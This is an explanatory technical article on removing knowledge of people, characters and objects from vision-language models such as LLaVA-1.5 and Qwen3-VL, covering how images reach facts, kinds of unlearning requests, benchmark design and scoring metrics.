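# Removing visual knowledge from vision-language models and checking that it is gone

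## How a vision-language model links a picture to a fact, and what unlearning means

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Many VLMs can name a well-known person from a photograph, and some can add facts that the photograph doesn't show, such as where the person lives. Those facts come from the model's training data. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen data or knowledge, without fully retraining it. Researchers study it because training data contains private, copyrighted and harmful material, and because deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it.

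Most of the experiments use open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (also called weights, the numbers adjusted during training). Many use LLaVA-1.5-7B, which *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced. It is old and much weaker than current commercial models, but its design is simple, and anyone can inspect it and change its parts.

### From a photograph to an answer

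*Where Identity Lives* (Ko, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a woman with the question "Where does this person live?" Suppose the right answer is Lyon.

The vision encoder, a neural network, first turns the photograph into lists of numbers. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) lists 24 layers in this encoder and 32 in the language model that follows it. CLIP divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. It turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024). These vectors are the image features.

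The language model takes inputs of a different size from the image features, so the projector converts them. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes the first LLaVA, in which the projector was a single matrix $W$, so that $H_v = W Z_v$, where $Z_v$ is the image features and $H_v$ is the converted ones. LLaVA-1.5 instead uses a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that multiplies by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies by a second matrix. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) gives its layer sizes as 1,024, 4,096 and 4,096. The photograph is now a sequence of 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, the same size as the vectors that represent words.

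The model also splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. Image vectors and text vectors enter the language model as one sequence. At every layer, the language model has one vector, called the hidden state, for each position in that sequence. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses $h^{\ell}_{i,v}$ for the hidden state of image token $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $h^{\ell}_{i,t}$ for that of a text token.

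Each layer updates the hidden states in two steps. First, attention moves information between positions by giving each position a weighted mix of information from itself and the positions before it. Then the layer's MLP processes each position separately, adding information that its weights associate with the hidden state there. Earlier work on text-only language models traced much of their recall of facts to these MLPs. So if the hidden state at some position represents a particular woman, an MLP can add a representation of Lyon, and attention in later layers can carry it to the end of the sequence, where the answer begins.

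After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs again for the next one. An answer can span several tokens, so Ko and colleagues score the whole answer, with tokens $a_1$ to $a_n$, given image $\mathcal{I}$ and question $q$, by adding up the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities:

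$$S_\theta = \log p_\theta(a_1 \mid \mathcal{I}, q) + \log p_\theta(a_2 \mid \mathcal{I}, q, a_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(a_n \mid \mathcal{I}, q, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

If "Lyon" splits into two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, then $S_\theta = \ln 0.4 \approx -0.92$, a 40% chance of exactly this answer. Many unlearning methods lower this score. But a lower score may only mean that Lyon has dropped from the most likely answer to the third most likely, so the model names another city while still encoding the right one. This is suppression rather than erasure, which would mean that the model no longer encodes the fact.

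Newer open models keep the same three parts but connect them differently. In Qwen2.5-VL, the projector groups neighbouring image features before converting them, and the results enter the language model like any other token (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Its successor, Qwen3-VL, compresses each 2 × 2 block of features into one token. It also takes features from three depths of the vision encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the first three language layers (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). A picture therefore enters Qwen3-VL's language model at several layers, so blocking it at only one may not be enough.

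### Two routes to the same fact

If the user leaves out the photograph and types "Where does Jane Doe live?", the name goes straight into the language model, without using the vision encoder or the projector, and the answer is again Lyon. We call a question with a picture and no name an image question (VQA in papers), and one with a name and no picture a text question (QA).

To locate the two routes, Ko and colleagues used causal tracing on a LLaVA-1.5-7B that had learned profiles of invented people. They ran the model on the right photograph, then swapped in another person's photograph, which lowered the right answer's score, $S_\theta$. They then repeated the swapped run while restoring the original activations of one component at one layer, and measured how much of $S_\theta$ returned. For text questions, they swapped the name instead. MLPs at the name tokens mattered most in layers 0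 to 5, and MLPs at the image tokens in layers 7 to 12. Attention mattered most at the last token, in the middle and late layers. It seems the model can use a typed name almost immediately, but must first combine information from many image patches to recognize a face. Ko and colleagues warn that curated profiles may make this pattern sharper than it would be for a real person whom the training data mentions in many places.

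To answer a question about a person from a picture of their face, a model must identify the person and then recall the fact. It can identify the person and still fail to recall the fact. Cohen and colleagues asked several VLMs to name the subjects of photographs, most of them celebrities, and kept only the subjects that each model named correctly. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly named 925 subjects. It then answered 45.3% of factual questions about them correctly when given the name, and 27.6% when given the picture. When asked for a subject's spouse, models often gave the subject's own name, which suggests that they identified the person but may have had too few layers left to recall the fact.

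In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested that explanation on more models. Eleven of their 14 VLMs recalled facts from pictures less well than the language models inside them did from text, again counting only images that the VLM had identified. In the LLaVA models, the identity became readable from the hidden states only in the middle to late layers, past the early MLPs that recall facts about a typed name. The researchers then copied the outputs of those early MLPs from the text-only model into the VLM. This recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, against 16% when they copied them into randomly chosen places, so late identification causes part of the gap. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by contrast, identified the subject early and used similar layers for pictures and names.

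The size of the gap depends on the model and on how the question is asked. The last two rows below come from *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which scored models on real people, landmarks and other concepts before any unlearning.

| Model | Study | From the picture (%) | From the name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Cohen and colleagues | 27.6 | 45.3 |
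| Qwen2-VL | Cohen and colleagues | 43.3 | 47.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Venhoff and colleagues | 19 | 30 (its original language model) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Venhoff and colleagues | 28 | 30 (its original language model) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Chew and colleagues, written answers | 15.8 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Chew and colleagues, written answers | 42.1 | 59.5 |

The studies used different questions, so the figures are mainly comparable within a row. When Chew and colleagues gave the same LLaVA model classification questions instead of asking for written answers, the gap shrank to five points (74.9% against 79.9%). Measuring unlearning requires these starting values. If a model answers 16% of image questions correctly before unlearning and 5% after, most of what it stores about the targets was never reachable through images, and may still be reachable through text.

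The gap also appears in large, recent models. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports drops of roughly 8 to 28 points when questions about cultural concepts use images instead of text, with the largest drop for GPT-5.2. The models were also poor at recognising the concepts in images, so part of the drop may come from the first step, recognition.

A test of unlearning must cover at least two routes to a fact. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) also test fingerprints, documents with the name masked, relations to other people, and the reverse route from an attribute to the person.

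### The formal definition

Write $\theta_0$ for the original parameters and $f_{\theta_0}$ for the model that has them. The forget set $D_f$ holds the examples whose knowledge must go, the retain set $D_r$ those whose knowledge must stay. Each example is a triple $(\mathcal{I}, q, a)$ of image, question and answer, with the image left empty for a text question. An unlearning method $\mathcal{U}$ produces updated parameters:

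$$\theta_u = \mathcal{U}(\theta_0, D_f, D_r)$$

Chew and colleagues split both sets and pass only the training parts to $\mathcal{U}$. They hold out the rest to test whether the change extends to photographs and questions not used in unlearning.

*On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) sets three aims for the updated model: it should no longer recover what $D_f$ contains, it should do as well as before on $D_r$, and it should keep its general ability with images and text. In their experiment, which used 500 photographs of each of ten celebrities, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had to stop naming three of the celebrities and continue naming the other seven. Four general benchmarks, including one for reading text in images, tested the third aim.

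The aims conflict. A model that answers every question with gibberish meets the first perfectly, and an untouched model meets the other two. The first aim is also loose, because $D_f$ is only a sample of the ways to ask about a person. Sun and colleagues therefore define success over the questions that could recover the target, by name, face or relation, and treat $D_f$ as the data available to the unlearning method. The definition leaves open whether the typed name should still lead to the facts after the face no longer does, which is the choice between association removal and concept removal.

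### Why retraining is the ideal, and what takes its place

Let $D$ be all the training data, $D_f$ the forget set, and $A$ the training procedure. The cleanest way to unlearn is to discard the model and train a new one on everything except the forget set, which gives $\theta^* = A(D \setminus D_f)$. The new weights can't contain anything learned from $D_f$ because it wasn't used to train them. *ERASER* (2023) makes the usual distinction between exact unlearning, which yields the same model as retraining would, and approximate unlearning, which aims to approximate that result with less computation.

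Retraining also shows how much forgetting is enough, because a reference model that never learned the target still gets some answers right. It can guess, for example, that a footballer in a French national shirt speaks French. Sun and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B for attributes of five invented people before teaching it anything about them, and 8.1% of its responses contained the right answer. If an unlearned model scores zero on such questions, that does not show better forgetting than the reference model's score. The unlearned model may be avoiding the right answer, which can itself be a trace of the target.

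The remaining training data, $D \setminus D_f$, is free of the knowledge only if $D_f$ includes every training example that contains it. For a public figure, that could mean thousands of web pages and photographs.

Retraining can also take a lot of computing. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 in about 26 hours on eight A100 processors, which many laboratories could repeat, but they were only joining and tuning parts that others had already trained. If the fact is in the language model or in CLIP, that earlier training has to be run again too. The Qwen Team reports pre-training Qwen3-VL in four stages on about 2.2 trillion tokens in total, also starting from a trained language model and a trained vision encoder. Outsiders usually can't retrain at all, because they don't have the original data.

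Attempts to avoid full retraining go back to 2015, when Cao and Yang proposed the general idea in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They were concerned with privacy and also with security, since a detection system may have to forget false examples that an attacker slipped into its training data. Their method, as *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) summarises it, rewrites the learning algorithm so that the model depends on the data only through a small number of sums. For example, a spam filter that counts words can forget an email by subtracting its words from the counts. A neural network has no such sums, because each training step starts from the weights that all earlier steps left behind. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule and colleagues trained separate models on separate blocks of data and combined their outputs, so that a deletion meant retraining only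 the model for the affected block. Accuracy fell as the number of blocks grew, and a developer has to set up the blocks before the first training run, so the method doesn't help with a VLM that already exists.

The remaining option is to adjust the finished model, mostly by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train it on a small set of chosen examples so that its weights shift towards the answers in them. Fine-tuning can add knowledge as well as remove it. Sun and colleagues used it to teach Qwen3-VL-8B their invented people, and the 8.1% rose to 98.6%.

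Many experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters for fine-tuning. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving $W + BA$, so training changes only $B$ and $A$. With the rank of 8 that Ko and colleagues chose, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. But if the adapter is kept as a separate file, removing it restores the original model, including the forgotten knowledge.

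Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) say their paper, *Single Image Unlearning*, was the first to apply unlearning to visual recognition in VLMs. They aimed for association removal, so that LLaVA would stop recognising Donald Trump in a picture but still state, when asked about him by name, that he had been president. They fine-tuned LoRA adapters on a single image of each target and tested on other images of it. They had no retrained model to compare against, so to see how a model responds to a person absent from its training data, they showed LLaVA 190 private photographs that could not have been in that data. It gave vague or wrong answers such as "man" or "John", so they trained it to give a wrong name for Trump too.

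Training on the wrong name alone did not work, because the model then connected the face with both names. Adding an invented description of Trump's appearance helped, but training on both could make the model lose the facts about him altogether. Li and colleagues had to include a true fact about Trump in the fine-tuning data so that the model could still recall facts about him when asked in text.

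## Deciding what must be forgotten and what must be kept

Suppose that Jane Doe, the woman in the photograph, asks a developer to make its VLM forget her. From a picture of her, the model can give her name, home city (Lyon) and job (architect). It gives the same city and job when someone types her name. Her request could mean at least four things.

| What the model must forget | Questions with her picture | Questions with her name |
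|---|---|---|
| One photograph | May still identify her, if other photographs taught the model her face | City and job, as before |
| Her face in any photograph | No name, city or job | City and job, as before |
| Her home city only | Name and job, but no city | Job, but no city |
| Everything about her | No name, city or job | No city or job |

Forgetting one photograph may change a model very little. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", stresses that exact unlearning only has to match retraining without the chosen examples. If the training data had fifty photographs of Jane Doe and the developer removes one, a retrained model would probably still recognise her, and the unlearned model may too. This would satisfy a photographer who withdraws a picture, but not Jane Doe if she wants the model to stop recognising her.

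A single photograph can also stand for a larger target, such as the person in it. Li and colleagues used one image of Donald Trump this way. The developer therefore has to write down whether the request covers the photograph or the person.

### Forgetting the face but keeping the facts

Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *MMUNLEARNER*, argue for association removal. They want unlearning to undo only the connection that visual training made between pictures of the target and the language model's facts. In the notation used so far, with $C$ for Jane Doe, they set three conditions:

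$$f_{\theta_u}(\mathcal{I}, q_C) \neq a_C \qquad f_{\theta_u}(\mathcal{I}, q_{\neg C}) = a_{\neg C} \qquad f_{\theta_u}(\varnothing, q'_C) = a'_C$$

The left-hand condition covers questions about who Jane Doe is and what her life is like, which the model must get wrong when given her picture. The middle condition covers questions about the same picture that are unrelated to her identity, such as the colour of her coat, which the model must still get right. The right-hand condition covers the text question, which the model must still answer by saying that Jane Doe lives in Lyon.

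Huo and colleagues also separated the two kinds of knowledge for a practical reason. When they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with existing unlearning methods on image questions alone, text answers about the same people often worsened more than the image answers did. Their method, MMUnlearner, changes only weights that matter more for the knowledge to be removed than for the knowledge to be kept.

*Preserving Cross-Modal Stability for Visual Unlearning in Multimodal Scenarios* (2025) also aims to unlearn visual information while preserving cross-modal knowledge. *AIM* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) changes only the vision encoder, so text answers stay the same.

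Association removal suits someone who doesn't want strangers to identify them from a snapshot. It also suits a public figure whose career the model should still describe. It helps much less when a person wants to keep their address private, because anyone who learns their name some other way could type it in and get the address.

The left-hand condition is also too weak, because any wrong answer satisfies it. In one of Huo and colleagues' examples, the unlearned model calls an architect a marine biologist, which counts as a success. This is harmless when the person is invented, but when the person is real, the model is now making a false statement about them. A specification should define which answers are acceptable, such as saying that it doesn't recognise the person.

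### Forgetting the facts as well

If a fact is private, a model shouldn't reveal it however a user asks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue this for concept removal in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* They write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (Jane Doe, lives in, Lyon), and turn it into two questions, one that names the subject and one that uses a picture instead. Both questions have the same answer, so the model should be unable to answer either after unlearning. They point out that a deletion request may identify the target in one form while later users ask in the other. For example, Jane Doe might send the developer her name and address, and a stranger might later upload her photograph and ask where she lives.

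A developer removing a concept has to decide how far the forgetting should spread. Liu, Chen and colleagues include questions that join two facts. For Jane Doe, one could be "Which river flows through the city where Jane Doe lives?" If the model answers "the Rhône", it reveals a good deal about where she lives, even if it refuses to name the city. The model should still be able to say that the Rhône flows through Lyon, so the developer has to block the answer about Jane Doe without removing that fact about the river.

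Each aim requires comparing the unlearned model with a different retrained model. For association removal, the developer would retrain without her photographs but with the articles that mention her. For concept removal, the developer would also leave out those articles and every other text that gives the same facts. A developer who uses the wrong retrained model will fail an unlearned model that met the request, or pass one that didn't.

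### Forgetting some facts about a person

Jane Doe may want only her home city forgotten. She may still want potential clients to find out from her name or picture that she is an architect. Guang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *PPU-Bench*, tested requests of this kind with 500 public figures, using facts that the models had already learned in their original training. They took the facts from Wikipedia and used GPT-5.4-mini to sort them into basic, normal and sensitive facts and to write questions about them. To check that the models had learned the facts, they put the questions to Qwen3-VL-8B and discarded those it answered poorly. This left 12,167 image questions and the same number of text questions.

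They set up three tasks:

- **Complete:** the model must forget everything about some of the people (5%, 15% or 30% of them) and keep everything about the rest.
- **Selective:** for each person, it must forget the sensitive facts and keep the basic and normal ones.
- **Personalized:** the facts to forget differ from person to person. Three language models each chose, writing as the person, which facts that person would want removed. Guang and colleagues took the majority choice and checked the reasons by hand.

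They ran six unlearning methods on Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma3-12B. The table shows one of them, gradient difference, which trains the model away from the right answers on the forget set and towards them on the retain set. The figures are Qwen3-VL-8B's percentage accuracy on classification questions before and after unlearning. The complete task used 30% of the people.

| Task | Facts to forget, from picture | Facts to forget, from name | Facts to keep, from picture | Facts to keep, from name |
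|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.4 → 14.0 | 60.0 → 62.3 | 62.1 → 62.7 | 62.3 → 64.6 |
| Selective | 65.3 → 34.8 | 60.2 → 31.2 | 59.9 → 64.4 | 62.3 → 65.4 |
| Personalized | 62.5 → 58.9 | 57.5 → 52.7 | 61.2 → 64.8 | 63.1 → 65.5 |
| Personalized, with a boundary loss | 62.5 → 23.5 | 57.5 → 32.3 | 61.2 → 60.6 | 63.1 → 62.8 |

On the complete task, the model lost most of its ability to answer from pictures and none of its ability to answer from names. Gemma3-12B did the same (62.7% to 10.7% from pictures, 62.5% to 62.9% from names). Guang and colleagues conclude that the training mainly suppressed visual identity and left the facts in place. They consider this a failure because they wanted the facts gone, but Huo and colleagues would consider it close to ideal. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that unlearning with pictures did carry over to text questions, so a developer can't assume either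 outcome.

The selective task produced more even forgetting, probably because it rules out a shortcut. A model that must forget everything about a person can fail every image question by no longer recognising the face. But if it must still give the person's job from the same picture, it has to keep recognising the face and lose the individual facts. The selective task also reduced general ability, which Guang and colleagues measured with MMBench, a broad test of image understanding. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 90.1% to 84.2%, and Gemma3-12B from 82.5% to 62.4%.

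Gradient difference barely worked on the personalized task. Here the model can't rely on a category such as "sensitive", because one person's fact to forget may be another's fact to keep. Guang and colleagues added a boundary loss that compares facts about the same person. Let $\ell(f)$ be the average negative log-probability per token of an answer to forget, and $\ell(r)$ that of an answer to keep. The extra loss for each pair is

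$$\max\big(0,\; m - (\ell(f) - \ell(r))\big), \qquad m = 1.5$$

The loss reaches zero once the typical token of the forgotten answer is at most $e^{-1.5} \approx 0.22$ times as probable as that of the kept answer. With this loss, accuracy on the facts to forget dropped to 23.5% from pictures and 32.3% from names, while accuracy on the facts to keep stayed within a point of its starting value. The experiment covered only famous people, and no real person chose what to delete, so it provides little evidence about how private individuals would decide what to delete or how well a model separates facts that it saw only a few times.

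A request can be narrower still, covering only one attribute of one person, such as a date of birth or a salary. In *Toward Fine-Grained Forgetting*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied such requests using invented people. They tested separately whether models retained other facts about the same person, facts about other invented people, and facts about real people. All the methods they compared had more trouble preserving the first group. A developer who measures retention only on other people, as is usual when deleting everything about a person, would miss this damage.

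### Forgetting one thing in a picture

A photograph of Jane Doe also shows her coat, the café behind her and perhaps a friend, none of which is part of her request. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) makes preserving general image understanding part of the goal, and gives the example of a model that describes a person's appearance without recognising them.

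Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ICED*, try to build this separation into the unlearning method. They worked with CLIP, the type of encoder in LLaVA, which gives phrases as well as images a vector, so that a picture of a turtle ends up close to the word "turtle". The method first has a VLM list the things visible in the forget images. It then writes each image's vector $z$ as a mixture of the vectors of those words, by solving

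$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \ge 0} \; \lVert Cw - z \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The columns of $C$ are the word vectors, and $w$ holds the amount of each. The second term pushes most amounts to zero, so a picture might be represented as a lot of "turtle", some "grass" and a little "stone". Setting the amounts of "turtle" and its synonyms to zero gives a vector for the picture without the turtle.

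Fine-tuning then combines three losses. One separates the target from the rest of the image, one pulls the image's vector towards the version without the target, and one keeps CLIP matching retained images to their captions. In a test on box turtles, the smaller of two CLIP models recognised 68.0% of them before unlearning and 1.2% after, while its accuracy on retained classes rose from 48.7% to 50.7%. After plain gradient ascent, which only trains away from the right answers, the model still recognised 14.5% of the turtles, and its accuracy on retained classes fell to 35.4%.

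These accuracy figures cover other classes of image, so they don't directly measure whether the model still recognises the background of a turtle photograph, which the method was meant to preserve. CLIP also doesn't answer questions, so the experiment can't show how a language model connected to it would answer questions about turtles. For Jane Doe, the same approach would at most break the link between her face and the other information the model has learned about her.

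### Characters, logos and their stories

A copyright holder may want a model to forget a character in every form, including drawings, toys, T-shirt prints and backstory. In *Erase Persona, Forget Lore*, Kwon, Yun and Kim (2026) built a benchmark for such requests. They had a language model invent 20 characters and logos to avoid using protected material, each with attributes such as a personality, a main ability and a home world. An image generator then drew them in varied scenes and as merchandise. The benchmark has 2,420 questions about these attributes, each identifying the character or logo by name or with a picture.

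Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on this material until their answers contained nearly every keyword from the correct ones, then made them forget 5% of it, equivalent to one concept in 20. They scored the result from the perspectives of the copyright holder and the company that runs the model. The copyright holder cares how many keywords are missing from answers about the forgotten material, including answers to new questions about new images. The company cares whether answers about the other characters still match the originals and whether the model does as well as before on general benchmarks. The figures below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, on a scale from 0 to 100.

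| Training method | Keywords missing, forget set | Keywords missing, new images and questions | Text overlap, other characters | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train away from the right answers (gradient ascent) | 82.1 | 86.4 | 50.5 | 74.5 |
| The same, but stay close to the original model on retained data (KL) | 72.1 | 73.1 | 51.6 | 74.8 |
| Make the right answers less likely than in the original model (NPO) | 42.5 | 39.2 | 60.9 | 78.3 |
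| Prefer refusals to the right answers (DPO) | 11.3 | 10.2 | 72.0 | 79.5 |
| Gradient ascent plus ordinary training on retained data (gradient difference) | 7.5 | 10.7 | 53.8 | 78.2 |

No method removed the targeted knowledge well while preserving the rest. Gradient ascent removed the most but lowered the overlap on other characters to 50.5, from 78.2 after the initial fine-tuning. Part of that drop came from changes in wording, since answers about those characters still contained 93.6% of the right keywords. But when Kwon and colleagues raised the share to be forgotten to 20%, gradient ascent, KL and NPO removed everything, and both overlap and keyword scores for the other characters fell to zero.

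The general benchmark scores in the last column reflect almost none of this. The model scored 73.6 before unlearning and at least that after every method, so a developer who checked only these benchmarks would have missed the harm to neighbouring characters. The tests used one small set of invented material and two older models, so the exact ranking of the methods may not hold for other data and models, but the need to test close neighbours of the target probably does.

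### Where the retained examples come from

To keep a model from losing too much, most methods train on a retain set alongside the forget set. The usual loss is a weighted sum, $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_f + \lambda \mathcal{L}_r$, with one term for forgetting and one for keeping. *CUSE* (October 2026) still sets up the problem this way. For a request like Jane Doe's, the retain set would hold photographs of other people and facts about them.

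Ko and colleagues see two problems with relying on a broad and representative set of retained examples. A deletion request arrives after the model is in use, when such a set is hardest to get. And if the developer keeps the set or rebuilds it from the training data, it has to hold personal data about many people to protect one, and those people may have the same objections as the person who made the request.

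Unlearning without a retain set can damage knowledge that should be kept. Ko and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B with invented people. Gradient ascent on the forget set alone cut correct answers about the targets from 72% to 36%, but it also cut correct answers about everyone else from 71.1% to 51.8%. Gradient difference, which uses a retain set, left 44% of answers about the targets and 66.5% of answers about everyone else correct. Lin, Lin and colleagues saw a similar effect in CLIP when removing aeroplanes. Without the loss on retained data, accuracy on the other classes fell from 66.6% to 55.9%, whereas with the full method it rose to 74.6%.

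There are several partial ways around the problem:

- **Write the data anew.** Liu, Chen and colleagues assumed that the original training data was out of reach and built their forget set from public facts in Wikidata. Guang and colleagues had the original models write out what they could about the people concerned. Both approaches work best for the famous.
- **Save a summary in advance.** Lee and colleagues need only photographs of the target and a list of attribute types, such as name and occupation. To protect everyone else, they use a statistic that records how strongly each weight affects the model's response to the people in its fine-tuning data. The developer has to compute it while it still has that data, so this doesn't help with a model for which nobody did.
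- **Use the forget images themselves.** Ko and colleagues' method, PAVA, trains the model to keep its old answers about hair, clothing and background in the target's own photographs.

Even if a method trains without a retain set, testers need one to find out what else the model lost. That set can be much smaller than one used for training, and it can consist of public figures and consenting volunteers.

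### A specification for the tester

Suppose the developer asks Jane Doe what she wants. She says that nobody should be able to use the model to identify her from a picture or to find out her home city by any means. Her work as an architect is public and should stay available under her name. Her request combines association removal for her face with concept removal for one fact, her home city.

Lin, Chen and colleagues offer a useful form for the pass marks. They drive the score on the forgotten attribute as low as possible while allowing each group of retained questions to lose only a fixed amount. For the forgotten questions, the limit below starts from the reference model's score rather than from zero. With $S$ for the share of correct answers:

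$$S_{\text{after}} \le S_{\text{reference}} + \delta \;\text{ (each forget group)}, \qquad S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}} \le \varepsilon \;\text{ (each retain group)}$$

The developer must choose $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ before testing and use enough questions to check those limits. With 100 questions and an accuracy near 60%, the sampling error is about 5 points, so the test could not reliably check a limit of 3 points. The values below are examples.

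| Item | What the tester receives |
|---|---|
| Must fail, with her picture | Her name, city, job and employer |
| Must fail, with her name | Her city, also in reworded questions and in questions that combine it with another fact ("Which river flows through the city where she lives?") |
| Must still work, with her picture | Hair, clothing, setting, objects and text in the image |
| Must still work, with her name | Her job, her employer and her published buildings |
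| Must still work, for others | Colleagues, people who look like her, other architects in Lyon, facts about Lyon, and general benchmarks |
| Acceptable answers | "I don't recognise this person" or "I don't know"; another person's name or a false city doesn't pass |
| Test data | Photographs and wordings that nobody used during unlearning, with at least 1,000 questions in each group |
| Reference | A model that never learned about her or, if there is none, the original model's answers about comparable people absent from its training data |
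| Pass marks | $\delta$ = 2 points and $\varepsilon$ = 3 points, for each group separately and never as an average |
| What the developer hands over | The changed weights, with any adapter merged into them; a filter that runs beside an unchanged model doesn't count |
| Depth | Whether the knowledge only has to disappear from answers, or must also stay away after brief retraining and be unreadable from the activations |
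| Personal data | Who supplied the retained examples, whether they agreed, and when the developer will delete them |

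## Choosing test data: invented people or real ones

The specification for Jane Doe requires a reference model that never learned about her, but developers usually can't provide one for a real person. Many researchers therefore invent people. They train a model on the invented people, make it forget some, and can then compare the result with a model trained only on the others.

Other researchers test on celebrities, landmarks and brands that models already know. This is closer to a real deletion request, but the researchers then have no reference model. The choice also affects the results, because models seem to lose facts that experimenters have just added (injected knowledge) much faster than facts from their original training (pre-trained knowledge).

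### How a benchmark with invented people works

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, built one of the earliest benchmarks of this kind. It has 500 invented people and 153 celebrities, and works as follows:

1. **Faces.** The researchers took 500 faces from ThisPersonDoesNotExist, a website of computer-generated portraits. Reviewers discarded images with visible flaws.
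2. **Biographies.** GPT-4o, a VLM from OpenAI, looked at each face and wrote a biography to go with it. One face became Lena Forsberg, an environmental scientist born in Stockholm in 1988, who lives in Oslo, earns €62,000 a year and has a cat named Saffron.
3. **Questions.** GPT-4o wrote 14 questions about each person. Seven come with the picture and seven use only text.
4. **Learning.** The researchers fine-tuned two open VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Idefics2-8B, on descriptions of all 500 people.
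5. **Unlearning.** They made the models forget 5%, 10% or 15% of the people (25, 50 or 75). The remaining people formed the retain set.
6. **Testing.** They tested the models on four sets of questions, before and after unlearning.

Two of the four sets are the forget set and the retain set. For the third, an image generator redrew the forgotten people's faces from new angles, and GPT-4o reworded the questions or wrote new ones. The fourth covers the 153 celebrities, who are not meant to be forgotten, so any drop in performance on this set is damage to pre-trained knowledge.

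The table shows the percentage of blanks in each set that LLaVA-1.5-7B filled in correctly before and after gradient ascent on data about 25 people.

| Test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten people | 25.8 | 17.2 |
| Forgotten people, new images and questions | 23.0 | 16.5 |
| Retained people | 27.8 | 19.0 |
| Celebrities | 17.4 | 8.7 |

The model's score on the targets fell by a third (top row), but it also lost about as many points on the people it should have kept, and half of its score on celebrities. There was also little knowledge to remove, because the fine-tuned model could fill in only about a quarter of the blanks to begin with.

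The multiple-choice results in the 2024 version of the paper may contain a copying error. Before unlearning, LLaVA and Idefics2 have the same accuracy on three of the four sets in the 5% test (47.86%, 46.11% and 51.80%), and two different models are very unlikely to match to two decimals three times.

The biographies also have a weakness, because Liu, Dou and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to choose a birth date that fits the person's apparent age. A model that was never trained on Lena Forsberg's biography could therefore guess from her picture that she was born in the 1980s. This is another reason to measure a reference model's score instead of assuming it is zero.

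### What the scores measure

Most of these benchmarks use some mix of three scores: accuracy, fill-in-the-blank and ROUGE-L.

**Accuracy** is the share of multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly. A typical question is "What does Lena Forsberg do? A: teacher, B: lawyer, C: environmental scientist, D: nurse." Random guessing scores 25%. A model that can answer 40% of the questions and guesses the rest scores 40 + 60/4 = 55%. So a fall from 55% to 25% means the model has lost everything this test can detect, and a score well below 25% suggests it is avoiding the right answers.

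In **fill-in-the-blank** (cloze) questions, the model completes a sentence such as "Lena Forsberg lives in ____, Norway." Liu, Dou and colleagues count an answer only if it matches the biography exactly. Lucky guesses are rarer with this format, but the score can overstate forgetting. If the blank is her job and the model writes "environmental researcher" where the biography has a similar title, the answer is marked wrong even though the model clearly retains some of the information.

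**ROUGE-L** scores a written answer by the words it shares with a reference answer. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{LCS}}{\text{words in reference}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{LCS}}{\text{words in answer}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

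Suppose the reference is "Lena Forsberg lives in Oslo", which has five words.

| Model's answer | LCS | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena Forsberg lives in Bergen | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| She lives in Oslo | 3 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Oslo | 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The wrong answer scores highest because it copies the form of the reference. A drop in ROUGE-L can therefore mean that the model has forgotten the city, or only that it now phrases its answers differently. Papers also differ in which version of ROUGE-L they use. The MLLMU-Bench paper gives recall in its main text and $F_1$ in its appendix.

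Some researchers add a language model as a judge to get around the wording problem. Liu, Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate answers from 1 to 10 for factual accuracy. An answer that gets a person's pet right but the pet's name wrong, for instance, should get a 5. But judges make their own mistakes. One worked example in GPT-4o's instructions treats 175 cm and 5 feet 7 inches as the same height, but 5 feet 7 is 170 cm.

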